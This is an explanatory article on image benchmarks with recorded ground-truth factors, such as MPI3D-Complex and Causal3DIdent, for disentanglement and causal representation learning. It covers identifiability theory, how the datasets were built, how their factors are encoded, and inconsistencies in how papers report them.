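# Image benchmarks with known ground-truth factors for disentanglement and causal representation learning

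## Why learned representations are tested on images with known factors

Some image collections record the quantities that produced each picture, such as the shape, colour and position of an object or the hue of the lamp lighting it. Machine-learning researchers call these quantities factors, or ground-truth latents, and use the collections as benchmarks. They train a neural network on the pictures, then check against the record whether the network has recovered the factors. One benchmark, MPI3D-Complex, contains 460,800 photographs of a robot arm holding everyday objects such as a croissant and a tennis ball, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MPI3D-complex*. It includes every combination of values for its seven factors, so knowing one factor does not help predict another. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma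 and colleagues, 2021) introduced Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images in which some factors depend on others through a causal graph.

Benchmarks with known factors are needed because, without further assumptions, images do not mathematically determine the factors behind them. A network can reconstruct its images perfectly and classify them without error even if it has missed those factors.

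### Factors, images and codes

Suppose a coloured ball stands on a table under a lamp. The scene's factors are the ball's position from left to right, the ball's hue and the lamp's hue, and z is the list of their values. A camera or a rendering program turns z into an image x. This process is the mixing function f, so x = f(z). It mixes the factors because the colour of a single pixel depends on whether the ball covers it, on the ball's hue and on the lamp's hue. Theorists often assume, as von Kügelgen and colleagues do, that f is smooth and invertible. Invertibility means that two different scenes never give the same image. This assumption is restrictive because a red ball under white light can look just like a white ball under red light, and a viewer needs to see the table to tell them apart.

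The encoder g is a trained network that takes the image x and returns a short list of numbers, the code g(x), which is the learned representation. An image in Causal3DIdent has 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, while a typical code has eight or ten numbers.

A code is disentangled if each number in it reflects one factor and no other. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note that the field has no single accepted formal definition, but most researchers share the intuition that changing one factor should change one number in the code. If the lamp changes from yellow to blue, for example, one number should change and the numbers for the ball should stay the same.

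Identifiability concerns the assumptions behind a method rather than any one trained network. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always generate different distributions of observations. The paper uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2.

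For images, strict uniqueness would ask too much. Nothing in a photograph fixes whether the code should give the lamp's hue in degrees or in radians, or whether it should come first or third in the list. Theorists therefore prove identifiability up to a named class of changes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, put this in terms of the composite map h(z) = g(f(z)), which leads from the true factors straight to the code, and they distinguish three classes to which h may belong:

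- h reorders the factors and rescales each one;
- h reorders them and passes each through its own smooth invertible function, so that the scale may bend;
- h is an invertible affine map, which keeps all the information but may blend every factor into every code number.

A code of the last kind is identified in a useful sense but not disentangled. Another form of identifiability is block-identifiability, which von Kügelgen and colleagues define for a group of factors c. It holds when part of the code equals an invertible function of c. That part then contains all the information about the group and nothing else, but it need not separate the individual factors. In the ball scene, a block might mix the ball's position and hue together and contain no information about the lamp.

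### When factors cause one another

So far nothing ties the ball to the lamp. In many scenes the factors do influence one another, and a structural causal model describes how. It is a set of equations, one per factor, each of which gives the factor as a function of its causes and of a noise term that is independent of the other noise terms. Causal3DIdent contains a charming case: the hue of a hare is centred on the hues of the background and the spotlight, in imitation of the camouflage of real hares. A simplified version for the ball would read

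lamp hue = u₁, ball hue = lamp hue + u₂,

with u₁ and u₂ independent. An intervention replaces one of these equations from outside. If someone repaints the ball, the lamp stays as it was; if someone changes the lamp, the ball's hue follows. The correlation between the two hues is the same whichever way one reads it, and so cannot predict both outcomes. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* with umbrellas: open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it.

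Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn such variables from raw data, often together with the graph that links them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) states that one must determine which latent variables the observations distinguish before asking which of them causes another.

The equations also show why dependence among factors matters. Substituting the first into the second expresses both hues, and hence the whole image, as a function of u₁ and u₂ alone. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) calls this the reduced form of the model. A method that searches for independent numbers would at best return u₂, the ball's departure from the lamp's hue, rather than the ball's hue itself. Although u₂ is a good description of the scene, the method would score lower on a benchmark that recorded the ball's hue.

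### Why images alone do not determine the factors

Return to the simpler case of independent factors. Let z₁ be the ball's position and z₂ the lamp's hue on a scale from yellow to blue, and suppose that each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of many scenes is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and define

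w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new pair has the same density as the old one, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second renderer, f′(w) = f(R⁻¹w), could take w = Rz as its input, where R is the rotation. Then f′(w) = f(z) for every scene, so the two renderers produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

The two descriptions are nonetheless entangled. Moving the ball one unit to the right changes only z₁ in the first description, but in the second it raises w₁ by about 0.71 and lowers w₂ by the same amount. Even with unlimited pictures, a researcher would have no reason to prefer "position" and "lamp hue" to "further right and bluer" and "further left and bluer".

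Statisticians have known this for decades as the factor rotation problem. They can solve it for linear mixing if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, because rotating such factors generally makes them dependent. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover the factors up to order, sign and scale.

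However, a camera is not a linear map, and the remedy fails for unrestricted nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that infinitely many solutions then always exist. One can be built by stretching each of the two uniform factors with a function of one variable until it is Gaussian, rotating the pair, and squashing each coordinate back until it is uniform. The new variables are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both original factors, and a sufficiently flexible mixing function can produce the same images from them.

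Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the difficulty to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. The construction takes any two measurements x₁ and x₂ and computes, for each observation, the probability that x₂ would fall below its observed value, given x₁. This new variable is uniformly distributed for every value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. If independence were the only test, the raw measurement x₁ would count as one of the true factors even when it is a mixture of them.

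Locatello and colleagues carried the result over to disentanglement. They proved that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many one-to-one maps preserve the joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to the original factors is therefore entangled with respect to the new ones. The images are the same for both sets, so more data does not help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where simple algorithms such as nearest neighbours do converge on the right answer as the data grow.

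The theorem is narrower than its usual summary. It covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary generative processes, whereas real scenes may have structure that favours one description over its rotated alternatives, and a network may happen to be biased towards the same one. The theorem does show that a method cannot succeed without both an inductive bias of this kind and matching structure in the data.

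When factors are causally linked, the direction of causation can also be ambiguous. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that if two standardised Gaussian variables are correlated, an equation in which the first causes the second fits as well as one in which the second causes the first. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) therefore call it impossible to learn causal variables and a causal model from passively observed pixels alone.

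### What methods add

Every proof of identifiability uses something beyond a set of unrelated images. The oldest such addition is time. Suppose the images come from a film in which the ball starts to move more, raising the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4, while the lamp behaves as before. The cloud of points becomes an ellipse, and the covariance of w₁ and w₂ changes from 0 to (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The rotated pair is no longer independent, so it can't be the original pair of factors. Requiring independence in every stretch of film gives a method many more constraints than requiring it once. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that any observed variable that suitably shifts the distribution of the factors can replace position in the film, such as the country in an international study.

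Another route uses views, which are two or more observations that share some factors, such as two photographs of the same ball under different lamps. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the shared factors content and those that may change style. They prove that, under their assumptions, if an encoder must give both views the same code and keep as much information as it can, the code block-identifies the content. Brehmer and colleagues show that pairs of images taken before and after random interventions also suffice for identification under mild assumptions, even when nobody records which factor changed.

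Labels are the most direct addition, since a researcher who has recorded some factor values can train the network to predict them. The remaining option is to restrict the model, usually by limiting the mixing function f. Requiring the matrix of partial derivatives of f to be orthogonal everywhere is too strict, because f can then only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, which cannot describe how a camera forms an image. Looser conditions, such as requiring f to be piecewise affine, allow a wider range of functions.

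All these guarantees depend on assumptions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* stresses that data from several environments identify the variables only if the model restricts what may change between environments. Proofs also typically assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so experiments are needed to test whether an actual network, trained on a finite set of images, learns anything close to the factors.

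### Why the factors must be on record

Accurate reconstruction is not evidence of disentanglement. By the rotation argument, a network that stores w instead of z can reproduce each image without error, because f′(w) and f(z) are the same image. In their training study, Locatello and colleagues also found no clear pattern by which reconstruction error could identify the disentangled models.

Accuracy on a later task is not a much better test. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, object that this criterion depends on the task, and that different tasks may favour different representations. For example, von Kügelgen and colleagues made views of Causal3DIdent images by cropping them tightly and distorting their colours. A simple classifier could then predict the object's class perfectly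 from the code, but the code explained none of the variation in the spotlight's hue and only 2 per cent of the variation in the background's. Even predicting every factor accurately would not prove that the code keeps them separate, because a linear predictor can undo a rotation that mixes them, for example by computing z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2.

Comparing a representation directly with the true factors avoids these problems, provided that the score suits the kind of recovery being tested. Ordinary photograph collections do not allow this comparison because nobody recorded factors such as the angle of the light or the distance to the camera when the pictures were taken. Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), who built the original MPI3D sets for *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, observe that collections such as CelebA, a set of face photographs, permit only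 qualitative evaluation. In practice, this means varying one number in the learned code at a time and looking at how the picture changes.

Adding labels afterwards would only partly solve the problem, because someone must first decide what counts as a factor. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a heated resistor, whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Two physical laws connect these quantities, so only two can vary freely, and a representation that tracks temperature and current is as faithful as one that tracks all four. The makers of a benchmark choose its factors, which makes it possible to score a representation, but only relative to their list.

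Researchers sort image sets into synthetic, semi-synthetic and real, but they use "semi-synthetic" loosely. Here an image set is synthetic if a program both chooses the factor values and draws a simple picture from them. It is semi-synthetic if the experimenter chooses the values but a realistic renderer or a camera makes the picture, and real if the values also come from the world. Both main benchmarks are semi-synthetic by this definition, although MPI3D-Complex is, understandably, presented as a real-world dataset.

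| Image set | Origin of the factor values | Origin of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Every combination of a few settings | Program that draws flat shapes |
| Causal3DIdent | Causal graph that the makers wrote | Realistic renderer |
| MPI3D-Complex | Every combination of a few settings | Camera |
| CelebA | The world, without a full record | Camera |

Using a camera makes the mixing function from factors to images real, but the relations among the factors remain as artificial as before. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) state this explicitly in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They photographed a light source through rotating polarisers and set its colour and the polariser angles according to their own causal model. Their images can therefore test a method's assumptions about how factors produce images, but not its assumptions about how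 factors in a natural scene influence one another.

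## Image sets with independent factors, from dSprites to MPI3D-Complex

In the simplest case, the factors are independent. Makers of image sets usually achieve this by full crossing, which means listing a few values for each factor and producing one picture of every combination. If the ball on the table could take three positions and two hues, and the lamp two hues, full crossing would give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 pictures. A picture drawn at random from the twelve shows any given combination with probability 1/12 = 1/3 · 1/2 · 1/2. The factors are independent because this probability is the product of the separate probabilities.

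Random sampling makes factors only approximately independent. *α-TCVAE* (2024) uses Teapots, a set of 200,000 renderings of a teapot with five uniformly distributed factors: two viewing angles and three colour channels. Any finite sample of this kind has small chance correlations between factors. Including every combination of factor values removes these correlations and ensures that every image has counterparts that differ from it in only one factor. However, adding a factor with ten values then makes the set ten times larger, and continuous factors such as angles are limited to the values on a grid.

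Factors can stay fully crossed when a researcher uses only part of a set, depending on which images are removed. Removing every small object leaves the other factors fully crossed, but if only the small red objects are removed, every remaining red object is large, so color and size are no longer fully crossed.

### The MPI3D apparatus

A program can render every combination of factors with a few nested loops, but photographing them all takes a machine. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* describes the one used for MPI3D. Black sheets block outside light, and three lamps inside light the platform fairly evenly. A robot arm in the middle holds an interchangeable 3D-printed object at its tip, and three cameras record the scene from different heights. A rotating table at the bottom provides the background, and the experimenters always turn it so that only one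 of its three colours (sea green, salmon or purple) is visible.

The arm has two joints. One turns about a vertical axis at the base and the other about a horizontal axis, and each moves through 180 degrees in 40 equal steps of about 4.5 degrees. The objects come in six shapes (cone, cube, cylinder, hexagonal prism, pyramid and sphere), six colours, and two sizes of roughly 45 and 65 millimetres. Seven factors therefore vary, and the number of pictures is

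6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800.

The six colours, six shapes and two sizes require 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 different objects. Each object requires 14,400 photographs, one for every combination of 40 × 40 = 1,600 arm poses, three backgrounds and three cameras.

These photographs form MPI3D-real. Gondal and colleagues also built two simulated copies with the same factors and the same number of images. They imported the platform's design files into a 3D graphics program, then adjusted the surfaces and camera positions by hand to match reference photographs. For MPI3D-realistic, they traced light rays from three rectangular lamps, and the results are almost indistinguishable from the photographs by eye. One difference visible at high resolution is a crack in the real floor. For MPI3D-toy, they simplified the model and used a faster renderer. Researchers can use the three sets to hold the factors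 fixed and change only how the images are produced.

Data files and papers call the two arm factors "horizontal axis" and "vertical axis", or the robot's x and y. These names can mislead, because the recorded numbers are steps of the two joint angles, not coordinates of the object. A network could reasonably encode the object's position in the image, but its code would then be related nonlinearly to the recorded factors.

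### A factor must be visible

A benchmark maker can accidentally violate the invertibility assumption by including a factor that can change without changing the image. No encoder can recover such a change from the image.

When different joint angles produce the same image, the usual cause is a symmetric object. If the arm held a cylinder whose long axis lay along the axis of a joint, turning that joint would spin the cylinder in place, and it would look the same at every angle. All six printed shapes have some rotational symmetry, so Gondal and colleagues arranged the arm so that the shapes' axes of symmetry never line up with the axes of the joints. A sphere is symmetric about every line through its centre, so neither joint's axis may pass through that centre. Turning either joint therefore moves the sphere to a new place.

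Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) built *dSprites*, the most widely used synthetic set, from white squares, ellipses and hearts drawn on a black background in 40 orientations. They report choosing the steps so that all the pictures differ, but this can't quite hold for evenly spaced angles. If the 40 values include both 0 and 360 degrees, the first and last pictures are identical. If they stop one step short of 360, the steps are 9 degrees wide and a square looks the same every ten steps. Because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, the picture doesn't always determine the recorded angle. A low score for orientation on dSprites is therefore partly due to these symmetries.

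Factors also differ in how visible they are. *Autoencoder for Synthetic to Real Generalization* used only the large MPI3D objects because, according to its supplementary material, even people cannot always tell the small ones apart. The remaining 518,400 images still include every combination of the other factors. Camera height, background colour and big arm movements cause the large changes in an MPI3D image, whereas a cone and a pyramid differ in only a few pixels. A network trained to reconstruct images therefore gains little from telling the two shapes apart.

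### MPI3D-Complex

The fourth MPI3D set replaces the printed solids with a coffee cup, a tennis ball, a croissant and a beer cup. According to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts a copy, its makers recorded it on the same robotic platform. The objects come in yellow, green, olive and red and in two sizes, and the remaining factors are as before:

4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 460,800.

MPI3D-Complex has 32 kinds of object instead of 72, again with 14,400 photographs of each. Every object appears in every colour, so a network cannot use one as a clue to the other, as it could outside the laboratory, where a tennis ball is usually yellow and a croissant is never green.

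The pictures come in a fixed order with the second arm joint changing fastest, and Hugging Face's *mpi3d-complex.py*, the script that loads the set, computes the labels from an image's place in that order. Counting from zero, the colour changes every 115,200 images, the shape every 28,800, the size every 14,400, the camera every 4,800, the background every 1,600 and the first joint every 40. Image 200,000 works out as follows:

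200,000 = 1 × 115,200 + 2 × 28,800 + 1 × 14,400 + 2 × 4,800 + 2 × 1,600.

Reading the multipliers as codes gives colour 1 (green), shape 2 (croissant), size 1 (large), camera 2 (the lowest) and background 2 (salmon), with both joints at their starting positions.

MPI3D-Complex has no official split into training and test images, and holding out the last fifth of the file would leave only red objects in the test set. Its colour codes also differ from those of MPI3D-real. Code 2 means olive in MPI3D-Complex but red in MPI3D-real, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MPI3D-real* shows. A colour predictor trained on one set therefore cannot be scored directly against the other's labels.

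MPI3D-Complex is thinly documented. Its makers distribute it with the other three sets and ask users to cite the 2019 paper for all of them, but that paper does not describe MPI3D-Complex. Its conclusion only mentions a plan to record objects with more complicated shapes and textures, under harder conditions such as dependence among the factors. MPI3D-Complex has such objects, but its factors are still independent. The makers' notes on it contain only a table of factor values and instructions for reading the file. They do not explain how the makers coloured the objects or how large "small" and "large" are.

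The set probably began as hidden test data. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge* (2019) announced a contest, run by many of the same researchers, whose second stage would use "complicated physical objects" that contestants had not seen. The organisers shuffled the hidden images so that their order would not reveal the labels. AIcrowd's *Announcement start of round 2* (2019) confirmed that both leaderboards would use real photographs. The file behind MPI3D-Complex is named "real3d_complicated_shapes_ordered", which would fit the contest images after they were put back in order. But the contest page does not list the objects, so the link is a plausible guess.

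### Choosing a set

The table lists the main independent-factor sets, with the numbers of values per factor multiplied together. Image sizes for pre-2019 sets come from Gondal and colleagues.

| Image set | Factors | Images | Size in pixels | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 | 64 × 64 | Drawn flat shapes |
| Shapes3D | 6 | 4 × 8 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 480,000 | 64 × 64 | Rendering |
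| Cars3D | 3 | 183 × 24 × 4 = 17,568 | 64 × 64 | Rendering |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 50 × 6 × 9 × 18 = 48,600 | 128 × 128 | Photograph |
| Falcor3D | 7 | 5 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 233,280 | 1024 × 1024 | Rendering |
| Isaac3D | 9 | 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 8 = 737,280 | 512 × 512 | Rendering |
| MPI3D-toy | 7 | 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 | 64 × 64 | Simple rendering |
| MPI3D-realistic | 7 | The same | 256 × 256, released at 64 × 64 | Realistic rendering |
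| MPI3D-real | 7 | The same | 512 × 512, released at 64 × 64 | Photograph |
| MPI3D-Complex | 7 | 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 460,800 | 64 × 64 | Photograph |

Matthey and colleagues describe dSprites as a unit test, which is still a fair description of its use, because a method that fails on white shapes against black is unlikely to work on realistic scenes. They count colour as a sixth factor, although white is its only value. Shapes3D, released by Burgess and Kim (2018) in *3D Shapes Dataset*, adds perspective and varying colour. Each image shows a single object in a room, and the factors are floor hue, wall hue, object hue, object shape, object scale and orientation. Cars3D varies only the car model and two viewing angles.

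SmallNORB shows 50 toys from five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals, under six lighting conditions and from 9 elevations and 18 directions. Gondal and colleagues mark it as not real-world and call MPI3D-real the first real-world 3D set of its kind, although SmallNORB's images are also photographs. MPI3D-real adds colour, a moving arm and the two matched simulations. SmallNORB's fifth factor is awkward because it identifies each toy by a number within its category, and the third truck has nothing in common with the third animal except that number.

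*Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (2020) introduced Falcor3D and Isaac3D, whose images are larger and more lifelike. Falcor3D shows one living room in which only the lighting and the camera change. Isaac3D, which has as many images as dSprites, shows a robot arm holding an object in a kitchen. Its nine factors include the wall's colour and the object's shape, scale and colour.

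In *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for using such sets: the factors are independent, and the images contain almost no noise. They add that the labels completely explain the data, and that they know of no realistic non-image data for which this is true. Photographs meet this condition less strictly than renderings, because photographing every combination of the recorded factors does not prevent small, unrecorded changes in the camera or lamps.

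Many identifiability proofs assume continuous factors and a smooth mixing function. In MPI3D-Complex, only the two joint angles are close to continuous. The other five factors have at most four values each, and some, like object shape, are categories such as croissant and beer cup with no smooth path between them. A test of a theorem with these assumptions should therefore focus on the angles, or use dSprites, where position and orientation have 32 to 40 values.

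The choice between the two photographic MPI3D sets depends on the comparison a researcher wants to make. MPI3D-real has simulated counterparts, so a difference in results can be attributed to the images. MPI3D-Complex was released without a rendered version. It also differs from MPI3D-toy in its objects, colours and number of factor values, so a difference in results between those two cannot be attributed to the images alone.

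### One name for four image sets

Many papers use the name "MPI3D" alone, but not always for the same image set. Hsu and colleagues describe theirs as having 460,800 images, four colours and four shapes, which match MPI3D-Complex, though they never use that name. In *L-VAE*, Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025) name MPI3D-Complex in the abstract but shorten it to MPI3D when they describe their datasets, so a reader who goes straight to the results table will miss which version was used. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) similarly shortens MPI3D-Real to MPI3D, while *Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) uses the same label for MPI3D-toy.

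The number of images shows which MPI3D variant a paper used only if it is 460,800, the size of MPI3D-Complex. The other three sets each have 1,036,800 images. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) gives the larger number and describes the images as rendered, which suggests the toy or realistic set. That description is weak evidence, because *Vector-based Representation is the Key* describes its photographs as "synthesized". *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) states that it uses the real variant.

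Some published counts are also wrong. *α-TCVAE* gives MPI3D-Real 103,680 images, a tenth of the true number. *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* lists MPI3D with 640,800, which matches none of the four sets and may be 460,800 with two digits swapped. Several papers mention 199 car models in Cars3D, which at 24 × 4 images per model would make 19,104 images, but the usual count is 17,568, enough for only 183 models.

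Confusing the MPI3D variants affects results because they differ in difficulty. Random guessing gets the shape right one time in six on MPI3D-real and one time in four on MPI3D-Complex. MPI3D-Complex also shows different objects from the other variants, and its images were made differently from those in MPI3D-toy and MPI3D-realistic. Two scores labelled "MPI3D" are comparable only if the papers used the same variant and the same metric. *Tripod* and *L-VAE* both use MPI3D-Complex but report no disentanglement metric in common.

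## Image sets with causally linked factors, from Causal3DIdent to CausalVerse

Full crossing, which includes every combination of factor values, makes the factors independent. To build an image set with causally linked factors, researchers write a structural causal model and sample each scene's factor values from it, causes before effects. A renderer then turns these values into an image.

These image sets differ mainly in how tightly a factor's causes determine its value. A loose link makes some combinations of values more common than others but still allows all of them, as many identifiability proofs require. A strict link, such as a law of physics, fully determines a factor's value from its causes. Anyone choosing a set should first check which kind of link it uses, and then whether the method needs single images, sequences or images with text.

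### From one teapot to seven objects

Causal3DIdent is based on 3DIdent, an image set whose factors have no causal links. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) introduced 3DIdent in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They wanted a disentanglement benchmark with shadows, changing light and a solid object, and built it on the rendering pipeline of CLEVR, an older collection of computer-generated scenes. Each picture shows a coloured teapot above a coloured ground, lit by a coloured spotlight that always points at the teapot from a point on a half-circle around the scene. The graphics program Blender renders each picture at 224 × 224 pixels.

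Ten numbers describe the scene: three for the teapot's position, three for its rotation, one for its hue, one for the ground's hue, and two for the spotlight's position and hue. All ten are continuous, independent and uniform, so together they are uniformly distributed over a ten-dimensional box. This suits the theory Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to test, because one of their theorems assumes that the factors are uniformly distributed over a convex region.

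For Causal3DIdent, von Kügelgen and colleagues added a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a human head to 3DIdent. Object class is therefore an eleventh factor, although papers often still count ten. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 275,000 images for 3DIdent and 277,000 for Causal3DIdent.

Four factors have no causes: class, spotlight position, spotlight hue and background hue. The last three are uniform between −1 and 1. The object's other factors depend on these four as follows:

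- class influences all three rotation angles;
- class and spotlight position influence the object's horizontal position, x and y;
- class, background hue and spotlight hue influence the object's hue.

Each dependent factor comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, truncated between −1 and 1. A factor's causes shift only the centre of that distribution. In the table, s is the spotlight position rescaled to between −π/2 and π/2, b is the background hue, and l is the spotlight hue.

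| Class | Centres of the rotation angles | Centres of x and y | Centre of the hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | −0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Hare | 0.35, −0.35, 0.35 | −sin s, −cos s | (b + l)/2 |
| Dragon | 0.35, 0.35, −0.35 | −sin s, −cos s | −(b + l)/2 |
| Cow | 0.35, −0.35, −0.35 | sin s, cos s | −0.35 |
| Armadillo | −0.35, 0.35, −0.35 | sin s, cos s | 0.7 |
| Horse | −0.35, −0.35, 0.35 | −sin s, −cos s | −0.7 |
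| Head | −0.35, −0.35, −0.35 | sin s, cos s | 0.35 |

The third position coordinate, z, is centred at 0 for every class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe all the object's factors as dependent, but in their table z does not depend on any other variable.

### Drawing one hare by hand

Suppose the class is hare, the spotlight position 0.5, the background hue 0.2 and the spotlight hue 0.6. Rescaling turns the spotlight position into s = 0.5 × π/2 = π/4. The centres are then

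x: −sin(π/4) = −0.71, y: −cos(π/4) = −0.71, z: 0,

hue: (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4,

rotation: 0.35, −0.35 and 0.35.

The last step is to draw seven values, one around each centre. A simple way is to draw each from the ordinary normal distribution and redraw any value that falls outside the range from −1 to 1.

Truncation makes the average factor values closer to zero than these centres. About 28 per cent of a normal distribution centred at −0.71 lies below −1, and truncation removes that part, so the hare's x averages about −0.47. Its hue averages about 0.29 instead of 0.4. Anyone who estimates the causal equations from the recorded factors should expect these averages.

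The hare's hue also matches its surroundings only loosely. In this scene, only about 35 per cent of hares would have a hue within 0.2 of the centre, and over all hares the background and spotlight hues together explain roughly a third of the variance in the hare's hue. This is useful because von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorems require a density that is positive almost everywhere. A truncated normal this wide gives every hue some chance in every setting, including hues that stand out sharply from the surroundings.

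A dragon in the same scene would have its hue centred at −0.4, well away from both surrounding hues. But if both surrounding hues are 0, the formula also centres the dragon's hue at 0, and the dragon blends in as a hare would.

As the signs in the table show, the spotlight's position shifts hares, dragons and horses towards one side of the scene and cows, armadillos and heads towards the opposite side, but does not affect teapots. If the seven classes are equally common, these effects cancel, and the average x is 0 at every spotlight position. The effects on hue also cancel, because a hare's hue follows that of its surroundings and a dragon's does the reverse. A researcher who computes correlations over the whole set could conclude that an object's position is unrelated to the spotlight's, although the two are related within six of the seven classes.

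Class also produces correlations between factors that do not influence each other. Armadillos tend to have a high hue and a positive second rotation angle, and horses a low hue and a negative angle, so the two factors are positively correlated across the whole set.

A test of dependent factors may therefore work better on one class at a time. The hare images have ten continuous factors, and the spotlight still influences x and y while the surroundings still influence hue. In the teapot images, no factor influences another, because all the centres are constants. These images resemble 3DIdent, except that their factors cluster around the centres instead of being uniform.

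### Invented links and real optics

The causal links in Causal3DIdent are all invented rather than taken from the laws of physics. The hare changes colour to suit the spotlight, which real hares do not do, although they do camouflage themselves. The other invented links include the dragon's contrast, the preferred angles of each class and the movement of objects with the lamp.

A blue spotlight makes any object look bluer, and Blender computes this effect along with the shadows. The spotlight's hue affects a picture of a hare in two ways. It shifts the hue that the sampling program draws for the hare, which is an invented causal link, and it tints the light that the hare reflects, which is part of the mixing function. To recover the hare's recorded hue, an encoder has to undo the tint but not the invented link, because the recorded value already includes the link's effect.

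The invented graph suits the theory of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which lets content influence style but not the other way round. Apart from the arrows that start at class, every arrow in the graph joins two positions or two hues. A researcher can therefore treat either all the hues or all the positions as style without any arrow running from style to content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues relied on such groupings when they compared ordinary image augmentations with direct changes to the factors.

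The causal graph limits which divisions of the factors into content and style can fairly test the theorem. For example, treating the spotlight's position as style and the object's position as content would make a style factor a cause of a content factor, which the theorem does not allow.

### Sequences and captions

Causal3DIdent consists of unrelated still images, so it can't be used with methods that learn from change over time. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) introduced Temporal Causal3DIdent, which contains image sequences with interventions. Sequences help because a factor can depend on the previous state of the scene, and a cause must come before its effect. The interventions also help by breaking the usual dependence between factors.

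Temporal Causal3DIdent has two versions, one with the same seven shapes and one with only the teapot. The teapot version is the sensible place to start because a model doesn't have to tell shapes apart, but position, rotation, lighting and colour still change.

Lippe and colleagues count seven causal factors, some of which have several dimensions. Causal3DIdent also has seven if its numbers are grouped into object position, object rotation, spotlight position, three hues and class. One paper may therefore report seven factors and another ten or eleven for much the same scene. The grouping still affects how hard the task is, because recovering the object's position as a block is easier than recovering x, y and z separately.

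Multimodal3DIdent, which Daunhawer and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds text. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026) describes it as pairs of images and text annotations. The images again show a coloured object against a coloured background under a spotlight of a different colour.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that one mixing function f produces both image views, so the views differ only because some factors changed. An image and its caption require two mixing functions, one that maps factors to pixels and one that maps factors to text. The image and caption may also depend on different factors. A caption might include the object and its colour but omit the exact angle of the spotlight, and then no encoder could recover that angle from the text.

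This makes Multimodal3DIdent better suited to methods meant to combine different kinds of measurement. Benhamza and colleagues give the example of a brain scan, a blood test and a genetic test, each of which reflects only some of the variables behind a disease. If a method assumes a single mixing function, a poor result on image and text pairs would be only weak evidence against its theorem.

### Circuits and springs

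Qualcomm's *Causal Circuit Dataset* (CausalCircuit) shows a robot arm interacting with buttons and lights, and has four causal variables. The simulation combines the physics of the arm with digital logic for the circuit. Chen and colleagues credit the dataset to Brehmer and colleagues and report that it contains 120,000 images.

People designed this wiring, so its links are also invented in a sense, but someone could build a circuit that follows them. The set is good for testing whether a method learns both the factors and the causal graph, because its four labelled variables allow only 543 graphs without cycles and a researcher can compare a learned graph with every alternative.

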